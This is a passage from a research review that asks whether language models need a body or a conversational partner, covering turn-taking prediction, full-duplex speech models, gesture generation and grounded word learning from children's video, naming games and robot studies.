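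This is weaker evidence of growth than it looks. Workshops on language and robots were already taking place in 2017, and many of the same people keep appearing. The paper's three authors were all at Dagstuhl in 2020, as were two of the special issue's four editors. A small group may just have kept talking to each other, which is useful but doesn't bring the rest of NLP closer to social robotics.

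Roboticists now use more language technology. Devillers and colleagues complained in 2020 that roboticists took speech tools off the shelf, and the teams who worked with Furhat and Jibo now do the same with language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The tools are now far better and easier to connect. Lee and colleagues moved their system from Jibo to another small robot, Reachy Mini, by replacing only the part that handles the camera, sound and head movements. A conversation cost less than five cents on average with a model from either of two companies. These improvements go some way towards the basic talking robot that Marge and colleagues wanted.

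But the borrowing goes mostly in one direction. These teams put what they knew about timing and attention into the software around the language model and left the model itself unchanged. The model learned nothing from the robots' conversations, so a chatbot that uses the same model is no better at noticing a pause. To teach the model these lessons, researchers would have to turn conversations with robots into training data. The ERR@HRI collection has less than four hours of them, whereas one of the turn-taking models in Skantze and Irfan's robot was trained on about 1,000 hours of telephone calls between people.

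## Can recordings of speech and video take the place of a body?

Skantze and Irfan improved the timing of the robot Furhat with software trained partly on recorded telephone calls. That training did not involve the robot's head or neck. If a program can also learn from recordings when to nod and where to look, the strong claim becomes harder to defend, because learning from recordings doesn't require a body.

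### Predicting who will speak next

Voice activity projection (VAP), which Ekstedt and Skantze introduced in 2022, trains a program to predict which of two people is about to talk. It needs recordings with a separate audio channel for each speaker.

1. During training, the program receives both channels up to some moment and predicts when each person will be speaking over the next short stretch of time.
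2. The rest of the recording shows what happened, so the program can correct itself. Nobody has to label anything, just as nobody has to label text for a language model to learn to predict the next word.
3. In use, the program receives a conversation as it happens and constantly updates its predictions for both people.
4. Researchers set thresholds that turn the predictions into decisions. When the probability that the current speaker will carry on drops far enough, the program treats the turn as over. When the probability for the other person rises far enough in the middle of a turn, it registers an interruption.

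*TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) tested VAP and 13 other systems on 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors. The 154 conversations covered six styles, including casual chat, argument and storytelling, and three people labelled each stretch of speech. The systems had to distinguish the end of a turn from a pause in the middle, and an interruption from a backchannel or a noise. The table shows how many turn endings and interruptions six of the systems detected, how often they gave a false alarm, and their median delay.

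| System | Turn ends found | False alarms | Delay | Interruptions found | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple volume threshold | 71.8% | 63.2% | −117 ms | 99.6% | 44.5% | 123 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms | 99.0% | 45.8% | 184 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, with meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms | 48.4% | 27.1% | 196 ms |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms | 94.5% | 10.7% | 994 ms |
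| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms | not tested | not tested | not tested |

VAP was the best of the systems that kept false alarms low. It took almost a second to recognise an interruption because "yeah" sounds much the same whether or not "but" is coming next. That delay may matter less than it seems, since the actors kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after somebody interrupted them. VAP gave more false alarms in casual chat (13%) than in arguments (9%), probably because people use more backchannels when chatting.

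People are still much faster than VAP. Leaving out interruptions, the actors began their replies a median of 151 ms before the other person had finished, whereas VAP needed 368 ms after the end to detect it. A program would then still have to produce a reply. The actors were in separate soundproof booths, so they must have relied mainly on each other's voices. They are a demanding standard, though, because they overlapped unusually often, in 64% of speaker changes compared with 43% in a well-known collection of telephone calls.

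The scoring can't fully credit a system for being as quick as they were. It counts a detection only if it comes between 250 ms before the end of a turn and three seconds after it, so a system that correctly detected the end 400 ms early would get no credit.

### Listening while speaking

VAP only predicts, whereas a full-duplex model also has to talk. Ordinary voice assistants wait for the person to finish, work out the words, write a reply and then speak it. A full-duplex model instead runs continuously in regular time steps, whoever is talking. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works in steps of 80 ms.

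At each step, software converts the latest 80 ms of the person's voice into numbers. A language model combines these with its previous token and outputs a new one, which can be a piece of a word, a pause of a certain length, or a signal to start or stop talking. A second model turns the words into sound. It receives each word 240 ms before the word's audio is due, because its speech was much harder to understand without this lead time.

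Suppose Mara asks this program where the bracket goes and then interrupts the answer. The table shows the model's options at each point.

| What Mara is doing | The model's options | What it might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Asking her question | Stay quiet or start talking | Stay quiet |
| Waiting for an answer | Stay quiet or start talking | Start talking |
| Listening | Say part of a word, pause or stop talking | "In the upper…" |
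| Saying "No, the other one" | Say part of a word, pause or stop talking | Stop talking |
| Explaining which one she means | Stay quiet or start talking | Start, say "mm-hm" and stop |

Fixed rules limit which tokens the model can select by setting the probability of all others to zero. Without these rules, a single badly placed word could produce a sequence unlike anything in training, which the model would then have to continue.

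The model can't take back a word it has already spoken, but it can change what it says next 80 ms later. This achieves much of the incremental processing in Schlangen's scheme. The whole system has to complete each step within 80 ms or it falls further and further behind. Chen and colleagues present this as a design requirement, not something they measured.

Other full-duplex models make no separate decision about whose turn it is. Moshi, for example, predicts its own words together with the sound of both speakers, and turn-taking emerges from those predictions. This is simpler, but developers have no separate turn-taking decision to inspect or restrict.

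### How much speech does a model need?

*An LLM Is All You Need* starts with Qwen3-Omni, a multimodal model already trained on large amounts of audio, although the title could suggest that a text-trained model can learn conversational timing with almost no extra training. Chen and colleagues state that they don't claim their method would work for a model that has never been trained on speech.

Given that starting point, the method needs very little computation. The researchers left the original model's 30 billion parameters unchanged and trained about 97 million new ones, which took 30.5 hours on one processor. The model first learned to process the numbers that represent sound, from about 270 hours of speech. It then learned to time its pauses, take turns, and handle interruptions and backchannels. The largest training run used about 1,150 hours of dialogue, much of it repeated from earlier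 runs. From the third stage on, training also penalised the model for drifting from its previous version's word choices, so that it would learn when to speak without changing what it said.

The researchers made the interruptions from ordinary exchanges by moving the person's next question earlier, so that it began 35 to 70% of the way through the model's answer. The two voices overlapped for about a second, and then the answer broke off. The model learned from these examples to stop when interrupted, even though it had no recordings of people interrupting each other. For backchannels, the researchers had only 701 different dialogues and repeated each one eight times.

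They tested the result on Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays recorded or artificial speech to a model and measures when it responds. The table compares the result with three open models and one commercial model.

| | Adapted Qwen3-Omni | PersonaPlex | Moshi | Freeze-Omni | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks when the person has finished | 99.7% | 99.2% | 94.1% | 33.6% | 100% |
| Speaks when the person is only pausing (real recordings) | 26.7% | 66.2% | 98.0% | 48.1% | 12.0% |
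| Delay after the person finishes | 0.44 s | 0.07 s | 0.27 s | 0.95 s | 1.47 s |
| Relevance of its reply after an interruption (0–5) | 2.7 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The adapted model was much better than the other open models at waiting through a pause, but its replies after interruptions were often not very relevant. On InteractionBench, a second test created by the team that adapted the model, it got 63% of the timing items and 26% of the spoken tasks right, while Gemini Live got 77% and 72%.

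Models that began with text alone are better evidence about text-trained models. Moshi began as one and was then trained on seven million hours of audio. SyncLLM, another full-duplex model, used 212,000 hours of artificial dialogue. Freeze-Omni comes closer to converting a text-trained model with little training. It leaves the model unchanged and connects speech to it using relatively little data, but it replied to only about a third of finished turns. One model from 2024 can't show that such a conversion is impossible, but nothing here shows that it works.

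Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D2*, also converted Qwen3-Omni to work in 80 ms steps, using roughly 680 hours of audio in the main stage of training. Their version replied to 99.2% of finished turns after about half a second. But it started talking during 79% of artificial pauses, compared with 17% for Chen and colleagues' version. The two papers report very different results for Freeze-Omni on this test, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

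Both teams started with the same model and neither gave it a body, so most of the difference probably comes from training. In Chang and colleagues' training conversations, the person's next turn could interrupt the model, start as soon as the model finished, or start after a silence. None of these cases teaches a model to wait when someone pauses mid-turn.

The model handled pauses better when it processed longer stretches of sound. With steps of about one second, it waited through 62% of pauses, but its replies then took 1.4 seconds. With the 80 ms steps, the conversion also lowered the model's score on a set of spoken questions and instructions from 86.8 to 70.1.

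A model trained on clean audio can also perform poorly in an ordinary room, where there is background noise. When Chen and colleagues added faint background noise to 13 test questions, the average score for answers from an early version of their model fell from 4.31 out of 5 to 1.10. They largely solved this by training with background noise and letting the parts of the model that handle sound adapt to it.

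### When silence is the right reply

Full-Duplex-Bench counts a reply after a finished turn as correct and an earlier reply as an intrusion, unless it is just a backchannel. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) object in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* that this ignores what the speaker wants. If Mara mutters "Who puts a hole there?" while staring at the panel, Joe doesn't need to answer. If she is explaining something complicated, an "mm-hm" mid-sentence is helpful.

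Their test, TACT, contains 9,728 moments from conversations, mostly real ones. At least three people judged what the speaker was doing at each moment. The speaker might be seeking an immediate answer, giving the listener time to think first, asking a rhetorical question, holding on to the turn, inviting a backchannel or similar contribution, or abandoning the sentence. The researchers then worked out how people's reply times are distributed in each case, including how often people say nothing.

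The timing score for a single moment compares the model's reply with that distribution:

score = 1 − (1/W) ∫ w(t) [P(t) − R(t)]² dt

Here P(t) is the proportion of people who would have started to reply by time t, and R(t) is 0 until the model starts to reply and 1 afterwards. The weight w(t) makes some times count more than others, and W is the total weight. The calculation runs from two seconds before the end of the turn to five seconds after it.

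About 85% of people don't answer a rhetorical question, so P(t) never rises above 0.15. If a model stays silent, the squared difference is at most 0.15², or about 0.02. If it answers, the squared difference from then on is at least 0.85², or about 0.72. Silence therefore scores far better, although it would be a miss on the older kind of test.

The best of 11 systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47 overall, compared with 0.86 for people. Moshi ranked second under the older scoring but tenth under the new. People replied within a second 78% of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer, 12% when the speaker wanted them to think, and 7% after a rhetorical question. Moshi replied that quickly at least 95% of the time.

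The systems also responded too late. People started 63% of invited backchannels while the speaker was still talking. PersonaPlex started 14% that early, and the other systems less than 6%. The models also typically talked for more than eight seconds where a person would make a sound lasting about one second.

People also adjust to whoever they are talking to, and learn, for example, to wait longer for someone who is slow to answer. Shamsaie and Modarressi gave each system a profile of the speaker's habits, such as how long that person usually pauses. When they replaced it with the profile of someone with opposite habits, the systems' timing hardly changed.

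The new scores matched people's judgements of timing better than the old ones, with a rank correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.46. But the people who labelled the speakers' intentions could see what happened next, which a program can't. The formula also gives its highest score to a reply at the moment when half of people would have answered. A program that always replied at that moment would score higher on timing than real people, whose timing varies.

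Explicit instructions might improve the timing of the models' replies. In *INSTRUCT-FD*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six full-duplex systems instructions such as "only listen" or "interrupt if the user says something contradictory", then tested them with artificial speech. A language model judged whether they had complied. Gemini did best, following 64.4% of the instructions. It gave suitable backchannels in 50% of cases when told to, up from 7.5% without the instruction, so instructions can produce at least some of this behaviour.

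No system interrupted correctly more than 12% of the time. Gemini never did so when the person said something unsafe or was searching for a word. No system could reliably make a correction like Mara's "Not that one".

### Generating gestures and expressions

Sound recordings don't capture the visible signals, so researchers have also collected video. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set from Meta with 4,065 hours of conversation between pairs of people, most of them in the same room. The 4,284 participants included friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers.

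Each pair spent about an hour on short conversations and activities. The two people received separate prompts. For example, one might have to describe a time when somebody criticised them unfairly, while the other had to ask about it. Professional actors improvised about a third of the material, which let the researchers include behaviour that is rare or unpleasant in a laboratory, such as bullying.

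Meta's models use the voices of both people to generate movement. For each video frame, 137 numbers describe the face and head, and 258 describe the angles of the joints in the upper body and hands. During training, the researchers take a real sequence of these numbers, *x*, and mix it with random noise, *ε*:

xₜ = (1 − t)ε + tx

This leaves out a tiny correction the researchers use. When *t* is 0, the mixture is pure noise, and when *t* is 1, it is the real movement. The model receives the mixture and both voices, and learns to predict *x* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. To generate new movement, it starts with noise and repeatedly changes it slightly in the predicted direction. Other software then turns the numbers into a video or a three-dimensional character.

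Because the model receives both voices, it can generate nods and smiles for a listener as well as gestures for a speaker. Gestures with a specific meaning are harder to generate because each one is rare in the data, so the researchers built a list of gestures that actors had made to illustrate particular words. They then trained a small extra component to choose from this list using the internal state of a speech model.

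Viewers judged the results by watching 20-second clips of a real person in conversation with a generated partner, comparing two versions of the partner at a time. One of the versions used the real partner's movements, reconstructed with the same software so that it looked similar to the others.

In the test of faces, 81 people watched 61 conversations. They preferred the real movements to those generated by all four models, though the best model came close. In the test of bodies, 105 people watched 71 conversations with faceless figures, and two models did about as well as the real movements. Viewers gave their lowest ratings to real movements taken from a different conversation, so they weren't just accepting anything that moved.

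These results may overstate how good the models are. The reconstruction sometimes made the real movements jittery or pushed a hand through the body, and viewers tended to prefer lively artificial behaviour to a real person sitting fairly still. Even so, a model can clearly learn from recordings alone to produce movements that suit a conversation.

### Does it help to see the other person?

The voices alone may account for most of this success. Some of Meta's models also received video of the partner, so that a character could return a smile, but viewers didn't prefer them. In the test of faces, the model with video came last, just behind a model of the same type without it. In the test of bodies, the model with video beat only the mismatched movements. These were preliminary models, so they may have used the video badly.

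Chu and Patel (2026), in *Face-to-Face*, also found almost no benefit from adding video of the other speaker. They collected 70 hours of interviews from Jimmy Fallon's talk show and trained a model to generate video of Fallon's response. The model received Fallon's voice and, in some versions, video of the guest from just before the response. On a measure of how closely the generated emotions resembled real ones (lower is better), it scored 1.8930 without the guest's video and 1.8907 when it relied on that video fully. Chu and Patel call the gains "small but consistent", but at some intermediate levels of reliance the score got worse, rising to about 1.94.

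Seeing a partner may still be useful in conversation. The model already had the audio of Fallon's response, so if Fallon was laughing at something the guest did, the laugh was in its input. A program that has to decide whether to laugh doesn't have that clue.

The Meta recordings also lack information about where the two people were in relation to each other, which matters a great deal for pointing. A separate camera filmed each person, so two generated characters placed face to face may not make eye contact. A model trained this way could learn what an arm looks like when somebody points, but not which object they are pointing at. Agrawal and colleagues suggest recording both people's movements in one shared three-dimensional space, which would improve the recordings without requiring the model to have a body.

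Producing a gesture is also different from understanding one. The viewers judged whether movements looked right, which doesn't test whether a model can tell that Mara is pointing at the farther bracket. The case for learning from recordings is therefore much stronger for timing than for pointing.

### A partner who can't answer back

Premise 4 of the argument from missing signals to a missing body held that a model must have a body to learn to use the signals of face-to-face talk. For timing, that is false. VAP learned from sound to detect most turn endings, and full-duplex models can stop when somebody interrupts. They don't do this as well as people, and a defender of the strong claim could argue that human timing is still out of reach for them. But the remaining errors look more like a problem of training. The two versions of Qwen3-Omni handled pauses very differently, though neither had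 a body, and the actors in separate booths managed human timing by voice. However, those actors, like the people in the typed conversations, had bodies when they learned to converse, and recordings can't settle whether that matters.

A model that learns from recordings is still an overhearer, and this affects testing as well as training. Jiang and colleagues tested Gemini and Moshi by playing them one side of a recorded conversation and having the model take the other. The recorded speaker could not respond to what the model said. Moshi gradually fell silent over long sessions, but it is hard to know how much of this was due to the model itself, because a real person might have noticed the silence and asked about it.

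The manufactured interruptions have the same problem. Chen and colleagues placed them partly at random, so nothing the model said could have caused them. The model learned to stop talking when somebody cuts in, but it could not learn that a confusing answer makes people cut in sooner.

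## Does learning with a body or a partner change what a model learns?

A model trained only on recordings cannot learn from the effects of its own words or movements. Researchers have tried to give models more to learn from, but their experiments vary three different things: whether the model can see what people are talking about, whether it can act on it, and whether a partner answers. Only acting could require a body, since seeing needs just a camera and a partner can answer by keyboard.

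### Seeing what a child sees

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on video from a head-mounted camera that a child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours they used cover about 1% of the child's waking life in that period. The model received still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, but no sound.

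It turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar when the frame and the utterance come from the same moment. For frame *i* in a batch, the error is:

error = −log [ exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ) ]

Here vᵢ represents the frame, uᵢ represents what somebody said at that moment, and the sum covers every utterance in the batch. The product vᵢ · uⱼ is large when the two lists are similar, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model has to separate good matches from bad ones. The error is about 0.69 if the right utterance makes up half of the sum, and close to zero if it makes up nearly all of it. A second error is calculated the same way from utterances to frames. The training data doesn't label which thing in the frame a word refers to, so the model can learn "ball" only because balls are in view more often when people say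 "ball" than when they don't.

To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures to choose from.

| Model | 22 words, frames from the child's videos | 64 words, objects on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |
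| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The shuffled version did no better than guessing, so the model must have learned from words and sights occurring together. But it mostly learned how things looked in one child's surroundings and had trouble recognising them elsewhere. It also confused "hand" with sand, because people mainly talked about hands when the child was playing in the sand.

Although the model had no body, it benefited from the child's, which it didn't control. A child who wants a ball turns towards it, picks it up and holds it in front of the camera, and a parent may name it at that moment. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and interactions with other people partly explain the model's success. The experiment didn't include a camera in the corner of the room, which might have recorded much less useful pictures.

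### More children and more video

The result also holds for other children. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children, and trained separate models on each child's recordings. On 41 words, the best scores were 51%, 43% and 49%. With about 3.5 times as much video of the same child, the score on the original 22 words rose only from 56.9% to 63.2%.

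The child whose model scored 43% often heard both parents discussing things that weren't in view, which Vong and Lake suspect explains the low score. Such talk is normal. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from 19 children and found that only 12.6% of what adults said closely matched something the child could see, with figures of around 16% in some families and about 8% in others. One adult, for example, told a child, "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows." The researchers measured the match with CLIP, which gave low scores to some pairs of utterances and images that people could match correctly, so the real percentage may be somewhat higher.

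Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, got much worse results from 863 hours of video recorded by children's head cameras. Their two models scored 53.6% and 50.5% on a test where random guessing scores 50%. The same kinds of model scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs. These results don't contradict the earlier studies, because this test was harder. It included rare words, adjectives and grammar, and some of the pictures were cartoons.

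Lin and colleagues blame the poor match between what children see and hear. To check, they gave some photographs the wrong captions. The better model's score fell as more captions were wrong, from 66.5% with none wrong to 48.8% with all wrong. With three quarters wrong, though, it still got 61.2%, well above its score with the children's video. Mismatched speech is therefore probably only part of the problem. The view from a toddler's head is also cluttered, and what people say to toddlers is short.

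Better methods may help models learn more from a child's recordings, even without a body to move. The model in *Objects Before Words* (2026) follows objects from frame to frame around each utterance, then matches the words to those objects instead of to the whole scene. It used recordings from the same child as Vong and colleagues' model and beat that model by a small margin, 2.6 points, on a 15-word version of their test.

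### Do pictures improve a model's language?

Lin and colleagues found no clear evidence that seeing also makes a model better at language more generally, for example at grammar. They scored the language part of each model before and after training it together with images. With the children's video, the scores fell from 72.4% to 71.4% for one model and from 58.8% to 54.6% for the other. The only improvement was with captioned photographs, from 76.2% to 76.4%, which is no more than the difference between two training runs.

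*Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?* (2022) cites a 2019 experiment by Ororbia and colleagues in which visual context helped language models learn. But such a benefit has been hard to show in the BabyLM challenge, where teams compete to train the best model on at most 100 million words. That limit is comparable to what people hear growing up, which is roughly 60 million words by the age of 5 and 200 million by 20. The 2024 challenge had a separate track for models that also learned from images. According to the organisers' report, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), no entry in that track beat the models they had provided as a starting point.

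These results count against the idea that adding images automatically makes a model better at language. They provide much less evidence about face-to-face conversation, because the tests mostly cover grammar and word meanings, which a model can learn from text.

### A naming game, step by step

In a naming game, two programs, or agents, have to develop words for things they both perceive. The AI researcher Luc Steels pioneered the method in 1995. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) describes a recent version with ten agents, who start without any words. In each round, two of them receive measurements of the same three to ten objects. One, the speaker, has to get the other, the listener, to pick out a particular object.

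When an agent learns a word, it stores a score for how well the word has worked, and a typical value and spread for each feature it can measure, such as size. It calculates how well a word fits an object like this:

fit = Σ wᵢ · exp(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ)

For feature *i*, the object's value is xᵢ, and the word's typical value is μᵢ, with spread σᵢ. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are measures of how much each feature matters for that word.

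Suppose that only size matters, and that the objects measure 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The speaker has to name the smallest.

1. The speaker knows "walibu", for things of about 0.25 with a spread of 0.1. It fits the three objects by 0.61, 0.22 and 0.004. The smallest fits best, so the word could work.
2. The speaker also knows "zapose", for things of about 0.1, which fits them by 0.37, 0.05 and 0.001. Both words have a score of 0.5. The speaker multiplies each score by the gap between the best fit and the next best, which gives 0.19 for "walibu" and 0.16 for "zapose". It says "walibu".
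3. The listener has learned "walibu" as a word for things of about 0.35. For the listener, the middle object fits best, so it points to that one.
4. The speaker signals that this is wrong and points to the smallest object.
5. Both lower their score for "walibu" from 0.5 to 0.4, and the listener moves its typical size for the word towards 0.2.

If the listener had chosen correctly, the speaker and listener would both have raised the word's score by 0.1 and slightly lowered the scores of competing words. A speaker with no suitable word invents one, and a listener who doesn't know a word learns it from the object the speaker points to. Step 4 is a crude form of the correction people make when they say "Not that one, this one."

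After 50,000 rounds, the agents succeeded about 90% of the time, and each used about 90 words. After a million rounds, each used about 50 words. On objects they had never encountered, they succeeded in 99.7% of rounds, and in 94% the listener would have chosen the same word as the speaker.

None of these agents has a body. "Pointing" means that the program selects an object, after other software has separated and measured the objects, a step that is very hard for models trained on children's video. The method worked equally well when the objects were chemical analyses of wine or records of card payments, which can't be physically handled. The game is therefore better evidence about partners than about acting. But Beuls and Van Eecke report no version in which an agent only watches others play, so we can't tell how much the partner's responses matter.

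In some earlier naming games, the listener had direct access to the speaker's meaning, which would make learning a word trivial. In *Grounded Lexicon Acquisition*, Spranger (2016) gave listeners no such access and had agents learn spatial words from continuous perceptual measurements.

### Learning grammar from the answers

Beuls and Van Eecke describe a second experiment in which a tutor asks questions in English about pictures of geometrical objects. The learner starts with no words or grammar, but it already has concepts such as colours and sizes and can carry out basic operations such as counting or picking out all the cubes.

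The tutor asks, "How many blocks are there?" The learner can't answer, so the tutor tells it there are four. The learner then searches for a series of operations that would give four in this picture, such as finding the objects, keeping the cubes and counting them, and stores this series as the meaning of the whole sentence. Later it gets the question "How many spheres are there?" and learns that the answer is three. By comparing the two sentences and their meanings, it works out the pattern "How many Xs are there?" and the separate words "block" and "sphere".

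The learner's first guess may be wrong, because "count the red things" also gives the right answer if the picture has four red objects. The learner keeps a score for everything it has learned, and wrong guesses score lower when they fail in other pictures. After about 25,000 questions, it answered nearly all questions correctly.

The learner can explain an answer as a series of steps, which is an advantage over predicting the next word. But its world contains only simple shapes, and the researchers supplied the concepts and operations in advance. Beuls and Van Eecke don't claim that agents like this will match language models soon. They accept that their criticism of language models would not apply to one trained on humanlike sensory experience with a humanlike goal in communicating, but they leave open how a machine should get that experience and goal.

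### Robots, feelings and hunger

Physical robots have learned far fewer words. *Language Acquisition Is Embodied, Interactive, Emotive* (Kennington, 2021) proposes teaching language to Cozmo, a small toy robot with wheels, a camera and a lifting arm. In an earlier study by McNeill and Kennington, people talked to Cozmo about objects in front of it, and it learned a handful of words in short sessions. It used a separate small classifier for each word, which can learn from a few examples but ignores any relation between words such as "red" and "ball". Kennington plans to combine these classifiers with a larger model of language and vision.

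Kennington argues that learning a language requires a body, spoken interaction and emotion. Kennington bases the case for a body mostly on the ages at which people learn words. Across about 27,000 dictionary entries, people learn the defined word at an average age of 11 and the words in its definition at 6.6. Early words also tend to be concrete, and nobody can learn "red" from a definition. Kennington says emotion matters because it is part of what many words mean, especially abstract ones. To give a robot called Cozmo something like emotion, Kennington proposes a program that predicts which of 16 feelings a person would see in the robot's behaviour.

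The only evidence about machines comes from the handful of words, and the rest is about people. The ages at which people learn words show that they build later words on earlier ones, though part of the age gap may come from how common the words in definitions are. They don't show that a machine has to learn in the same order. Cozmo's "emotions" are people's impressions of it, and a program could learn to predict such impressions just as well for an on-screen character.

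Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, think robotics has focused too much on the outside of the body. They want models to also track internal states such as energy, temperature and stress, and act to keep them within safe limits. Their example is a dinner guest who hears "Where is the salt?" On their account, understanding the question involves the guest's sense of where their own body is, what a hand can do with a salt shaker, and what the speaker wants.

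Kadambi and colleagues also rely mainly on evidence from humans. Some of the same brain areas are active when people do something and when they watch others do it, and signals from inside the body affect memory and emotion. They show that several multimodal models failed to recognise a human figure made of dots when the picture was rotated by 20 degrees. An early version of Gemini called one such figure a constellation. But this is a failure of vision, and they expect more training to help. They also cite simulated agents that helped each other only when researchers linked the agents' internal energy levels. That experiment tested helping, not language learning, and they say that nobody has yet given a multimodal language model internal states in the biological sense.

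*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* comes closer to a direct test. It reviews work with a simulated robot, Reachy, that makes up two-syllable words and learns from a carer's responses which of them get it food, drink or something interesting. The paper then introduces its own simulated agent, whose body wears out and can die. The agent learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it. When the researchers reset its body after each encounter, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected how long it would live. In this experiment, a lasting body changed what the agent had to gain from speaking. That body was a set of numbers in a simulator, so the effect didn't require a physical robot.

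### Does the learner need an answer?

The evidence from children is mixed. *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds heard names for new objects. At first, they picked the right object more than 70% of the time. Five minutes later, children who had received no feedback did no better than guessing, but feedback helped others remember.

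But children can also learn by overhearing other people. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, studied Tseltal infants, whose families seldom speak to them directly. The infants knew common nouns, and greetings that they could have learned only by overhearing. For some words, overhearing is evidently less of a handicap than one might expect from the argument about learning from recorded dialogue. However, these infants lived among the people they overheard and could watch what happened after each greeting.

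For machines, a partner can be another program. In 2025, BabyLM added a track in which a small model can learn by interacting with a larger one. *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar idea with dialogue games, in which players talk to reach a goal and the rules determine whether they succeed. The researchers trained a small Llama model on some of these games, then tested it on new rounds of the same games, on games it hadn't trained on, and on standard tests.

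Training the model to imitate successful games made it better at new rounds of those games but worse at other things. When it learned from its own games by reinforcement learning, it improved more evenly and kept its other skills. This fits the overhearer argument, since the model that only copied other players learned less that it could use elsewhere. The games were played entirely in text, so the benefit came from taking part rather than from having a body. However, a score at the end of a game is a much simpler response than a puzzled look, and the model can learn only what the rules reward.

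### The acquisition puzzle

Schlangen's acquisition puzzle is whether the human order, from conversation to formal writing, is essential or incidental.

Part of the answer may be that a child who knows no words can't use words to learn others, and has to rely on what is happening in the room. Beuls and Van Eecke give the example of a child who hears "bear gone" as a toy bear disappears, and then "ball gone" as a ball does. The child can work out what "bear" means from these two scenes, and can then use it to make sense of "gimme bear". As children learn more words, those words provide some of the information that they first had to get from the scene.

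This makes face-to-face interaction essential at the start for a learner that begins with nothing and hears a few million words a year. A text-trained model also begins with nothing, but it learns from far more language than a child ever hears. Perhaps a body and a partner mainly reduce how much language a learner needs. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) suggests using agents that develop their own language to test whether lacking a body and a partner explains why language models need so much more data than people. Beuls and Van Eecke consider comparing the amounts of data almost meaningless, because learning from a word in a text is so different from learning from a word in a conversation.

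Models also don't seem to learn in strict stages. *Language acquisition* (2023) tracked grammatical skills in language models during training and found that the skills developed in parallel, at different speeds, rather than one after another. However, this finding concerns the order of skills within text, so it doesn't directly address the puzzle about the order of situations.

Some models, such as Moshi, have already learned in the reverse order, first from text and then from recorded speech. Moshi's turn-taking is poor, but the order of its training may not be the reason.

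The evidence from children can't settle the puzzle, because children learn to talk before they learn to read legal contracts. It is also limited for younger children. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of embodied language learning in children, researchers have found signs that older children use their senses and movements to process words, but they either haven't found such signs in younger children or haven't looked for them. Most of these experiments also tested single words in artificial tasks, rather than in the face-to-face situations in which children learn.

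Children can't learn formal writing before conversation, but a model can. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same conversations and formal writing, one in the human order and one in reverse, and then compare how well they interpret phrases like "Not that one, this one." If both did equally well, the human order would be incidental, at least for that kind of model.
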